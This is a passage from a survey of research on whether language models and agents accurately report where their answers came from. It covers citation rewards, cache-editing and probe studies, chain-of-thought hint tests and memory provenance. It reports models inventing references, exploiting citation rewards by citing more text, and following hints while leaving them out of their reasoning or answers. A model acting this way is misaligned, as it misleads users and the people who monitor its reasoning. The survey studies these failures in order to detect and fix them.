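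Most of these rewards measure support. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for training research agents, part of the reward is the share of citations that point to a source the agent really retrieved. A model judge also gives each cited claim 1 point if the cited text fully supports it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. An uncited claim gets full marks only if it doesn't need a citation. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar combination:

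citation reward = 0.6 × support score + 0.4 × format score.

A report with perfectly formatted citations that support nothing would still score 0.4. The judge's instructions also count a statement as "fully supported" if *most* of its information is in the source, so an agent could earn full marks while regularly claiming slightly more than its sources support. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises a related worry about training on human preferences, which rewards answers that look supported. If that is why models invent references, making the models larger won't solve the problem by itself.

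*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward that needs no judge. The model gets a passage from a published paper with a citation missing, searches for the missing source, and is rewarded only for picking the paper that the human author cited. This trains it to identify the right source for a sentence someone else wrote, so the method doesn't address which sources influence the model's own writing.

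Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, come closest to rewarding influence. Their reward compares how probable the model finds its own sentence with only the cited text in the context and with everything *except* the cited text:

reward = log P(sentence | cited text only) − log P(sentence | context without the cited text).

Suppose the sentence has a probability of 0.5 with the cited text alone and 0.05 without it. The reward is log(0.5/0.05), or about 2.3. If the model knows the fact from training, the sentence may have a probability of 0.5 both times, which would make the reward zero.

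The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter model propose ten citations for each sentence, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the model to prefer it. Citation F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 73.8 to 77.9 after training, and to 79.1 when the trained model also chose among ten proposals. At first, the model learned to simply cite more text. On one dataset, the average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens and F1 fell from 64.1 to 60.5. The researchers prevented this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training examples, so that length no longer indicated which citation was better. F1 then rose to 71.5.

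Longer citations may earn more reward partly because documents repeat facts. If two sentences state the same fact and the model cites only one, the answer stays probable when that sentence is removed, so the reward is low until the model cites both. The reward also can't do much about sentences the model writes from memory, because it only chooses among proposed citations and doesn't teach the model to omit them. Chuang and colleagues scored the results with a model that judges whether the cited text supports the answer, so the improvement in F1 doesn't show whether the citations became more faithful.

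Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test in training. The program would paste words from the model's answer into an uncited passage, run the model again, and penalise the model if the citation moved. This needs no judge and takes little enough compute to repeat many times, but they haven't tried it. A model could learn to ignore stray fragments at the end of a passage but still match words everywhere else. The researchers would therefore have to vary where and how they plant the words, and measure the result with a different test, such as changing the facts.

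## What models say about where their answers came from

Most people who read an AI answer can't rerun the model with a source removed or record its internal values, but they can ask the model where the answer came from. The reply, a *source report*, is useful only if it depends on how the model produced the answer. Otherwise the model may be naming a plausible origin, as it does when it attaches a post-rationalized citation to a finished sentence.

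In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied how four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters report where their answers came from. They edited the models' stored internal state after the models answered and before asking them about the source.

### What the cache stores

A model processes text through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a *key* and a *value*, and stores them in the *key-value cache* to avoid recomputing them. The keys determine how much attention a later token gives to each earlier one, and the values hold the information the later token receives.

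A token's key and value depend on the text before it as well as on the token itself. A model therefore caches different keys and values for the question "What is the capital of France?" after a document about Paris than after one about snow. This allows researchers to replace the cached keys and values for a question without changing its wording.

### Three explanations for a source report

Afendulev's group started with 155 simple facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and book authors, and wrote one-sentence documents for each. The model read one document, answered a question, and then had to give the source of its answer in one word, "context" for the document or "knowledge" for its own knowledge. The researchers told it to follow a relevant document even if the document contradicted its own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from that knowledge.

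| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

The researchers kept only the runs that followed this pattern, which made up at least 92% of runs in most conditions. One model often refused to answer after an irrelevant fact, which lowered its share to just over 80%.

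A model could arrive at these reports in three ways:

1. It rereads the document and checks whether the answer is there.
2. It judges the answer against its own knowledge, and reports "context" if the answer is something it wouldn't have said itself.
3. It reads state that it left in the cache while answering.

To test the first explanation, the researchers let the model answer "Tokyo", then either deleted the document's keys and values or replaced them with those of the sentence about Ottawa, and asked for the source. A model that rereads the document should now report "knowledge". No report changed in any of the four models, even though each model could quote the replacement sentence when asked. Similarly, when a model had answered "Paris" from memory, inserting a document that stated "Paris" never produced a report of "context".

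Next, they took two runs with the same question and answer, "Paris", but different documents and therefore different reports. They copied the cached state of the question and answer from the first run into the second, without changing the second run's document. In every eligible run, on all four models and in both directions, the report switched to match the run the state came from. Copying state from a run with the same kind of document did not change the report.

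This is also evidence against the second explanation, because the model knows that Paris is the capital equally well in both runs. The researchers also moved the question's state alone, from a run about snow into a run in which the model had read and answered "Tokyo". Qwen3-8B then always reported that "Tokyo" came from its own knowledge, even though it could still read "Tokyo" from the document in 97% of cases. The same edit worked only 26% of the time on Qwen3-32B. Because the larger models gave uneven results, the researchers moved the question and answer together in the main test.

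The findings also held on longer Wikipedia paragraphs. At least 98.4% of the "context" reports stayed the same when the document was deleted or replaced, and 97.2% to 100% of reports matched the transplanted state.

### Steering the report

A transplant copies a huge quantity of numbers, most of which presumably have nothing to do with sources. For the two smaller models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B, Afendulev's group looked for the part that matters. At each layer, they averaged the difference between the question's values after a supporting document and after an irrelevant one, and did the same for the answer's values:

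direction = average of (values after a supporting document − values after an irrelevant document).

After the model had answered a new question, they added or subtracted a multiple of the direction:

new value = old value ± strength × direction.

They fitted the directions on some kinds of fact, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and tested them on others, such as painters and inventors. At strength 3, steering reversed 98.9% to 100% of the reports across all four kinds of document. Steering with random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

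Strength 3 is a large change, since strength 1 already equals the average difference between the two conditions. At strength 1, steering reversed between 0% and 42.6% of reports. A large artificial change might work without telling us much about what the model normally does, so the next experiment is more convincing. The researchers copied only the part of the state that lies along the fitted directions (in the keys as well as the values) from one run to another, at its natural size. That changed 97.9% of OLMo's reports and all of Qwen's. Copying everything except that part changed only 1.1% of OLMo's reports and none of Qwen's.

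The same directions also influenced the answers. The researchers applied them at strength 2 while the model read the question and answered, and instructed the model to do the opposite of what they were steering it towards. Steering towards memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's (for example, from "Tokyo" to "Paris"). Steering towards the document switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's.

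### Available or used?

The cached state may record only that the document contained an answer, not which source the model used. Comparing supporting documents with irrelevant ones can't distinguish these possibilities, because a supporting document both makes an answer available and usually leads the model to use it, while an irrelevant document does neither. If a document states that the capital of France is Paris, and the model answers "Paris" and reports "context", the answer may still have come from memory, which would make the report false. The steered answers don't distinguish the possibilities either, because a signal that the document contains the answer would also push the model towards using the document.

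Afendulev's group tried to separate the two by keeping the document fixed and instructing the model either to trust it or to distrust it. Directions fitted this way also changed source reports. But the instruction changed the answers too, so these directions may partly reflect what the answer was, a question the researchers leave open.

These experiments kept only the runs that began with the expected report, so they don't measure how accurate source reports are in general. The models read one short document and chose between two labels, with their written reasoning turned off. An agent with thirty pages in its context would have to name the right page. It may also have dropped some pages to save space, and the software then usually recomputes the state of all the text after them. The experiments kept the old state after deleting the document, so a real agent might not give the same report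 after such a deletion.

### A probe for context and memory

Researchers can also examine a model's internal state instead of relying on its source report. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. Their main probe, which is linear, takes a weighted average of these numbers across layers, multiplies each resulting number by a learned weight, and converts the sum into a probability that the answer came from parametric knowledge.

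Each training example gives the model only one possible source for its answer. Software picks a name in a Wikipedia passage and uses three prompts to test whether the model can produce the name without the passage. If it can, the software removes the name from the passage, so the model has to recall it. Otherwise the name stays, and the model has to read it. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence such as "The town is called", and the researchers record the model's state as it fills in the name. This method produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

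The linear probe's macro-F1 score was 0.91 to 0.92 at the first word of the model's completion and up to 0.96 at the end of the name. Macro-F1 averages performance on the two classes, and a perfect score is 1. A classifier given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording carries some information about the class, but far too little to explain the probe's score.

Availability is a problem here too, because in the training data the name is always in the passage when the model reads it and never there when the model recalls it. The probe could therefore learn to detect whether the passage contains the answer, rather than whether the model got it from there. Brink's group checked by putting the correct answer into an unrelated paragraph, and the linear probe's score fell to 0.72. The probe also attributed 87% of answers to the passage when both passage and memory could have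 supplied them. That may be right, but this test doesn't confirm it. Replacing the fact in the passage with a false one, as Abbas and colleagues did, would show which source the model used.

The fairest figure is probably the one from passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, because the answer then shows which source the model used. The probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 on these passages, which is better than an earlier probe designed for such conflicts (0.64 to 0.76) but well below 0.96.

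Brink and colleagues then used the probe to study mistakes. They gave the model some questions it could answer from memory, paired with an irrelevant paragraph, and others it could answer only from the paragraph provided. Errors were up to about 70% more common when the probe indicated that the model had drawn on the irrelevant paragraph, and about 30% more common when it indicated that the model had used memory but needed the paragraph. These increases are relative, so if 20 in 100 answers are wrong when the model uses the right source, a 70% increase makes it 34. Using the wrong source doesn't necessarily cause the extra errors, because a difficult question might lead the model both to use the wrong source and to answer incorrectly. Many answers were also wrong when the model had used the right source.

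### Hints missing from the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this "chain of thought" recorded everything that influenced the answer, nobody would need to ask for a separate source report. Researchers test whether it does by asking the model a multiple-choice question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint that favours a particular wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

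Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test, using six kinds of hint, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they still mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

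Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 exam questions. One hint gave a Stanford professor's opinion, and another told the model that it had picked the suggested answer in an earlier conversation. Others revealed what the grading program expected or quoted a stolen answer key. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and according to a model judge, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of those runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases but their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%.

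These rates are much higher than Anthropic's. The difference must come largely from the tests, because DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and its rate was 39% in Anthropic's and 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably made them easier to mention.

The measured rate also depends heavily on the definition of "acknowledge". The judge had to decide whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint. Young's other method automatically counted certain phrases as an acknowledgement and used judges only for the remaining cases. For the professor hint, the judge's rate was 53.9% and the other method's was 97.3%. Models apparently almost always mentioned the professor, but often then argued for the professor's option as if they had worked it out themselves.

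Many readers never open the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searches the same experiment's reasoning and final answers separately for words related to the hint. In cases where the model followed the hint, these words appeared only in the reasoning 55.4% of the time, in both the reasoning and the answer 32.4%, in neither 11.8%, and only in the answer 0.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best record in its reasoning, left the hint out of the answer in 92.5% of cases after mentioning it in the reasoning.

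The true gap may be smaller, because the keywords include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which are much more likely to appear by accident in a chain of thought with thousands of words than in a short answer. The models also weren't told to disclose their influences, so a short answer that leaves them out doesn't show that a model was hiding them.

### Asking newer models directly

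Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked models to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none" if they had answered from their own knowledge. Each prompt also included a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The study tests whether the models' source reports are accurate, which Afendulev's group did not test, and it includes some of the leading models of late 2026.

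To find out whether the suggestion affected the answer, the researchers asked each question four more times without it. The suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once in the four runs without it. It counted as not influential if the model gave a different answer despite the suggestion, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four runs without it. They left out the cases in between.

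| Model | Named the suggestion when it was influential | Named it when it wasn't | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of two rates: how often the model names a suggestion that influenced its answer, and how often it leaves out one that didn't. For GPT-5.5, these rates are 55% and 77%, which average to 66%. A model that always or never names the suggestion scores 50%. None of the eleven commercial models scored above 66%.

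Wrong suggestions rarely swayed these models, influencing them on at most 5.9% of trivia questions and 11.8% of questions about popular misconceptions, so most of the influential cases come from the second set. Some accepted answers in that set have unusual wording, such as "No comment", which a model may use only because the user suggested it, perhaps without changing its view. Zhou's group found that this caused many of the omissions in the models they trained, and it may explain some of the commercial models' omissions too.

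How honestly a model reports one kind of source also doesn't reliably predict how honestly it reports another. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the user's suggestion in only 8% of the cases where the suggestion influenced its answer, but it named an answer key in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) in 92% of the 40 cases where the key did. GPT-5 never named the key, though the key influenced only eight of its answers.

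Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models to report more accurately. To test whether each piece of information had mattered, their software reran the question without it. The software then corrected the final line to match and trained the model on the result. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on user suggestions rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Part of that gain is easy to achieve, because a model that adopts a wrong suggestion has usually been influenced by it. When the researchers counted only answers that agreed with the suggestion, the score still rose from 0.49 to 0.77.

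Training the same model to report influences in its *reasoning* didn't help the reader, as it scored 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the final line. Training Qwen3-8B on user suggestions alone lowered its score on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because it mostly wrote "none" when a tool had supplied the answer. Adding tool outputs, retrieved passages and another AI's answers to the training raised the score to 0.84, but about one report in six was still wrong across the sources tested.

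### Cues that arrive through tools

Tool outputs matter most for agents, which get much of their information from them. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared identical text placed in the user's message and in the result of a tool call. They gave 15 open models questions with two sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the text showed which side the user favoured. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

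The researchers measured how often, when an answer took the user's side, the models wrote in their reasoning that they had decided to tailor it to the user. Every model did this less often when the information came through a tool than when it came from the user, by 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also did it less often when it had to infer the preference. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between user and tool in only seven of the 15. Warning them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

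Some of these answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence, because there were only two sides to choose from and the share of answers that took the user's side was between 43% and 58%. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue. But the model could still have picked a side on those questions for its own reasons, in which case it didn't tailor its answer to the user and had nothing to disclose. Rerunning each question several times without the cue, as Zhou's group did, would show how often that happened.

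### How an influence can bypass the text

A hint can affect the answer without passing through the written reasoning, because its keys and values stay in the cache and the model can attend to them directly when it writes the final letter. At every step, the model's internal state has thousands of numbers, but the model writes only one token. Young suggests that models learn to leave hints out of their answers because their training, like that of the search agents, rewards right answers and not disclosure.

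Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence of this gap between state and text in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*. They trained a probe on the model's state at the last word of the hint to predict whether the hint would make the hinted answer much more probable. When the probe detected an influence, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 28.6% of cases for Llama 3.1 and 23.1% for Gemma 2. The model's state therefore contained information about the hint's effect before the model wrote any reasoning, but the reasoning usually left it out.

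The probes in this study, which also covered two other tasks, were right 83% to 91% of the time, so some of the apparent omissions are probe errors. A probe also shows only that the information is present in the model, which may not use it. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) therefore treats probe readings as predictions until someone shows that altering the model's internal state changes its behaviour. Afendulev's group showed this for source reports, so their case for a usable internal signal is stronger than this study's.

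Hong and colleagues next trained the models to make their reasoning agree with the probe. On the hint questions, the best method raised the agreement score from 0.57–0.60 to 0.69–0.73. Among the cases that improved, removing the hint changed 59.5% of answers before training and 62.7% after, so the models still relied on hints about as much and had mainly changed what they reported. Qwen3-8B most often improved by no longer crediting hints that hadn't influenced it, rather than by reporting hints that had.

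Part of the written reasoning may also come too late to affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work that calls reasoning "performative" when a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. A hint could have determined that answer early on, and the rest of the text would only argue for it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. Suppose a hint makes a model reconsider option C, and it finds a good argument for C. That argument may be the real reason it chose C, even if the text never explains why it reconsidered C. A reader who can follow the argument may not need to know about the hint, but a reader who is counting opinions does, because five models that all saw the same hint, such as a professor's guess, can look like five independent judgements.

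## Remembering who said what

In a long conversation, a statement may have come from the user, from a colleague who passed it on, or from a guess the agent made an hour earlier. An agent that mistakes its guess for something the user said will treat any error in it as fact.

Psychologists call the ability to work out where a memory came from *source monitoring*. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye studied one part of it, *reality monitoring*, which means distinguishing what you perceived from what you imagined. In their account, people infer a memory's origin from its qualities instead of storing a label with it. Perceived events tend to leave more sensory detail, and imagined ones more traces of thinking. In *source amnesia*, which Daniel Schacter and colleagues described in 1984, someone remembers a fact but not where it came from. They might remember that a restaurant closes on Mondays, but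 not whether a friend told them or they read it on a website.

Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, applied the term "source amnesia" to language models. They asked LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from 2023, to describe detritivores (organisms that feed on dead matter) and then cite a source for its description. It cited a paper that doesn't exist. The comparison with source amnesia is loose here because training doesn't normally store a record of which document taught the model a fact, so there was no stored source to lose. It is also loose for a conversation that is still in the context, where each message is labeled with its writer. A model that confuses the speakers there is more like someone misreading a transcript. The comparison fits best when software condenses a conversation into notes, which can keep a fact but omit its source.

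### The user's word or the model's own

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six open models a test that psychologists use on people. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and the others were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. Each item is a pair of words. The model either receives both words and copies the second, or receives only the first and makes up the second. It then states whether it was given the second word or made it up, and how confident it is.

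In the first experiment, this question came immediately after each pair, and all six models identified their own words every time. That isn't very impressive, since the context still showed whether the second word had been missing, and most of the models were also biased towards claiming words as their own. Their accuracy on supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 was right 94.4% or 100% of the time, depending on the format, while the smallest standard Gemma was right only 47.9% of the time in one of the two formats.

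Many of the mistakes began with copying errors. In the other format, the same Gemma model replaced 63.2% of the supplied words. If a model has replaced the user's word with its own, "I made it up" is arguably the right answer. But copying errors don't explain all the mistakes, because in the format where it scored 47.9%, Gemma copied 129 words correctly and still claimed almost half of them as its own.

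In the second experiment, the questions came at the end, after the model had worked through 10 or 20 pairs. Without feedback, the models averaged 76% accuracy for supplied words and 38% for words they had produced themselves, the reverse of the pattern in the first experiment.

This looks as though the models remembered the user's words much better than their own, but most of the gap is bias. A model that always answered "the user supplied it" would score 100% on supplied words and 0% on its own. On average, these models gave that answer for 76% of the supplied words and 62% of their own, so the origin of the word made a difference of only 14 points. A standard measure that separates real discrimination from bias is

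d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of its own words that the model correctly claims, F is the share of supplied words that it wrongly claims, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means the model can't tell the two apart. The averages above (H = 38%, F = 24%) give about 0.4. For most of the individual models, d′ was close to zero. Llama 3.3 was the exception, at 2.0 with the shorter list and 1.6 with the longer one, and a single model that good is enough to produce most of the 14-point difference.

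Ranjan and colleagues see the reversal as support for Johnson and Raye's account, in which words from outside are easier to trace because they leave richer detail. The reversal doesn't support that account if most of the models were guessing and simply guessed "the user" more often.

Feedback on each answer removed this preference on average but didn't help the models overall. Accuracy became 56.5% for supplied words and 56.7% for their own, so the average of the two fell from 57.4% to 56.6%. The effect differed between models. With the shorter list, Llama 3.3's d′ rose from 2.0 to 2.3, but its confidence became misleading. A randomly chosen correct judgement had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about a third of the time. This may partly reflect different confidence levels for the two kinds of word, because within supplied words its confidence became more informative.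 The smallest Gemma's d′ fell to −0.95, so it could partly tell the two kinds of word apart but labelled them the wrong way round. Feedback also made copying errors more common.

Like these models, people in earlier studies with similar word pairs tended to attribute imagined words to an outside source, but they told the sources apart at well above chance. Related words make people more likely to form false memories, whereas in the first experiment such words made the models' copying slightly more accurate.

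"Delay" also means something different for a model, which could in principle reread the list in its context, while a person has to recall it. Ranjan's group ran the models in a program called Ollama at its default context length, and don't report whether the longer conversations fitted. If they didn't, the software may have cut off some of the early pairs. Llama 3.3's good results make it unlikely that this explains the whole failure.

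All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and no one seems to have published the same test on the current leading models. The closest work on newer models tests other abilities, such as whether a model can recognise its own writing without being told who wrote it. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers disagree about whether models can do this. Some studies found above-chance recognition, but the ten models in *Know Thyself* (2025) rarely did better than chance.

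Other experiments suggest that models at least contain a signal of which text is their own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that a model's predictions are more certain when it continues its own text than when it continues another model's. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that could distinguish words they had intended to write from words researchers had inserted into their answers, apparently by checking the words against their earlier internal activity. Neither result shows that a model can use such a signal to report who said what twenty messages ago.

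### One note, three histories

A model can't use a past conversation that is no longer in its context, so many agents have a *long-term memory*. Software, usually including a language model, reads each conversation, writes short notes and stores them for later searches.

Suppose an agent helps a company to plan events. The table shows three ways in which it could end up with the same note.

| What happened | Stored note | What to do when the user asks for a venue |
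|---|---|---|
| The client wrote, "June would suit us best." | The client prefers June. | Search for June dates |
| A colleague wrote, "I think they'd like June." | The client prefers June. | Check with the client first |
| The client asked about hotel prices in June, and the agent inferred a preference. | The client prefers June. | Ask which month the client wants |

Months later, the agent finds only the middle column. It will probably search for June dates in all three cases, and if someone asks who chose June, it can only guess. If the client now writes "September", the agent can't tell whether they have changed their mind, as in the first case, or may never have wanted June, as in the other two.

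Real memories contain such inferences. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had stored about its users, 96% of them without an explicit request. A model judge rated 77% as stated or paraphrased from what the user had written, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files that the judge didn't see. One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". The inference is reasonable, but the note doesn't show that the user never said it.

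In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often notes lose the source of a claim. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. In each pair, the user states a claim directly in one history, while in the other the same claim comes only from a tool, an outside document or the assistant, and the user never adopts it. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned these histories into notes under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from popular memory systems.

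When the claim didn't come from the user, the models left it out of their notes 74.0% of the time. They stored it with its origin intact 8.2% of the time, and 17.8% of the time they stored it in a form that implied more authority than its source had. So when they stored such a claim, they lost its origin about two times in three. Models lost origins in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, and in the other one the model stored none of the claims. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of lost origins (5.2%), but mainly because it stored only 11.2% of the claims.

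More detailed instructions helped the models remember who said what. When Zhan's group required the models to store the claim, 55.8% of claims lost their origin. When the group also told them to record who said it, any uncertainty, and whether the user had agreed, that share fell to 9.9%.

They then tested what agents do with such notes. Each agent received a note and a task in which it should act on the note only if the claim came from the user.

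| What the agent received | Acted when it shouldn't | Acted when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Note without its origin | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Note with its origin in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Note without its origin, plus a correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Note with its origin in words, plus a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Writing "a colleague reported" in the note therefore helps much less than a separate label, probably because the label relates directly to what the agent is allowed to do. In a full run, where a model had to work out the labels itself, wrong actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

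These labels depend on whether a message came from the user, the assistant or a tool, so they wouldn't be enough for the June example. If the agent reads its email through a tool, the client's and colleague's messages would get the same label.

### Two memories that keep the evidence

*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MEMIR, a system that divides memory into entries of different types. Entries called *spans* hold exact quotations from the conversation. Others hold names, times and events, which help with searching. A model also writes *claims*, the only entries the system may treat as facts, and every claim must link to at least one span.

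A search can match any type of entry. The software then follows the links from each match to the claims it belongs to, and discards matches that aren't linked to a claim. It groups each claim with its evidence, ranks the groups, and passes up to six of them (ten for longer histories) to the model that writes the answer. The model is instructed to say so if the groups don't contain enough evidence.

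For the colleague's message, MEMIR would store the words "I think they'd like June" as a span and link a claim to it. But the instructions for writing claims tell the model to write "the underlying fact" and avoid words like "said" or "asked". The claim would therefore probably read "The client prefers June", the same as the plain note, and only the linked span would show that a colleague had said it. The answering model also receives the span, so it can detect the difference, but nothing requires it to.

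The rule also leaves the problem of citation correctness unsolved in the agent's memory, because it requires only that a claim has a link, not that the linked words support it. A link to the client's question about hotel prices would be enough to authorise the agent's own inference.

*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a system that keeps three stores: a timeline of events, a graph linking people and projects to those events, and a set of documents about the user built from the user's own notes. Every item has a timestamp, a pointer to the original message or file, and one of five origin labels: SCAN, INFER, DOC, DIALOGUE or MANUAL. New facts don't overwrite old ones, so the agent can still find out that the client first wanted June, then September. In the June example, INFER should mark the agent's own conclusion, but DIALOGUE could apply to both the client's statement and the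 colleague's report, so the agent would have to follow the pointer to tell them apart.

The system searches the three stores at once and combines the answers. Each search works under a "citation lock": its answer may cite only items that the model opened during that search, and the cited items must support every claim in the answer. Otherwise the system should give no answer.

Zhu and Wu argue that this makes fabrication "structurally excluded". Software can enforce the first condition by refusing citations to unopened items. The second requires a judgement about meaning, and Zhu and Wu describe no separate check for it. A model could open the colleague's message, write that the client had confirmed June, cite the message, and still meet the first condition.

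### What the memory benchmarks score

Both systems did well on standard tests. LoCoMo, which Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, contains ten long two-person conversations. With GPT-4.1-mini, MEMIR had the best judged scores on three of LoCoMo's four usual types of question, but not on those that combine facts from several sessions. Its average across the four types, weighted by number of questions, is about 83%, against 82% for SimpleMem, one of its strongest rivals. On BEAM-100K, which has 400 questions about much longer histories, MEMIR averaged 48.3 out of 100, against 40.7 for the next system. Agent Zero Memory scored 93.6% on LoCoMo and 95.6% on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about conversations between a user and an assistant. It beat the next system on LongMemEval by fewer than four questions. The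 two systems' LoCoMo scores aren't comparable, because Agent Zero Memory used much newer models.

None of these scores measures whether a system can identify where a fact came from. In Jin's and Zhu's tests, a model judge compares the answer with a reference answer. LoCoMo labels the messages that contain the evidence, but *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), for example, uses these labels only to analyse the results. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer because it has separate questions about facts stated by the user and facts stated by the assistant. It also records where the evidence is, but uses this only to score the search. A system that stored an assistant's restaurant recommendation without noting who made it could still name the restaurant and get full marks.

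Jin and colleagues write that MEMIR's gains are especially strong on tasks that require "source tracking". None of BEAM's ten categories tests this directly. MEMIR did make large gains on contradictions and on questions whose answer isn't in the history, and keeping the evidence may well help with both. But Zhu and Wu didn't measure the score without the origin labels or without the citation lock, so their results don't show that either one contributed.

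LoCoMo does test speaker attribution indirectly, since an answer about the wrong person is usually wrong. It also has 446 "adversarial" questions, which are unanswerable or misleading. Such a question might ask one speaker about something the other did. Researchers commonly leave these out, and both Jin's and Zhu's groups used only the other 1,540. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026), which stores messages with their speakers' names, reports 70.9% on all 1,986 questions.

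The answer key has problems too. *We audited LoCoMo*, by penfieldlabs, found errors in 99 of the 1,540 reference answers, some of which credit the wrong speaker. A system that answered every question correctly would therefore score 93.6%, unless the judge accepted some answers that didn't match the key. Agent Zero Memory also scored 93.6%, so its 1.1-point lead over the next system means very little. The audit also found that the judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers.

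Some newer tests check more directly where information came from. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) put all ten LoCoMo conversations into one memory. When a question concerned a speaker who shared a name with someone in another conversation, 54% of the prompts contained a fact from another speaker's conversation. Filtering by conversation partner reduced this to 30%. *VoxMem* (2026), a benchmark for spoken conversations, distinguishes invented answers from real content attributed to the wrong speaker or session. Li (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues*, reports accuracy of only 26% on questions that combine facts from several people, even when the models received the right evidence, so better search wouldn't fix the problem.

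A proper test would start as Zhan's group did, by placing the same claim in several histories and changing only its source. The sources should include the agent's own guesses and two people with the same name, and some histories should contain a later correction. The test would then ask about the claim ("Which month does the client prefer?") and about its source ("Who said so, and in which message?"), and score the two answers separately. *REMORY* (2026) presents a method for compressing long contexts that raised the citation score by 4.0 points but the amount of information recovered by only 0.4, so a test that scored only the first answer would miss almost all of the improvement.

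The test would also have to allow for guessing, as d′ does in the word-pair experiment. An agent might store "The client prefers June" for all three histories in the table and always name the client as the source. It would score 100% on a benchmark that tests only the month, but would name the right source in only one history out of three. Separate scores for each type of source would show that it got that one right by always giving the same answer.

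## Passing findings from one agent to another

An agent that condenses a conversation into notes often leaves out who said what. In a research system with several agents, search agents send summaries to a writing agent, which may never see the original pages. If a search agent reports only that several sources confirm a date, the writing agent can't tell whether those sources had separate evidence or copied each other. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) cites an analysis that traces a large share of failures in such systems to information lost or misread between agents.

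### One guess on five pages

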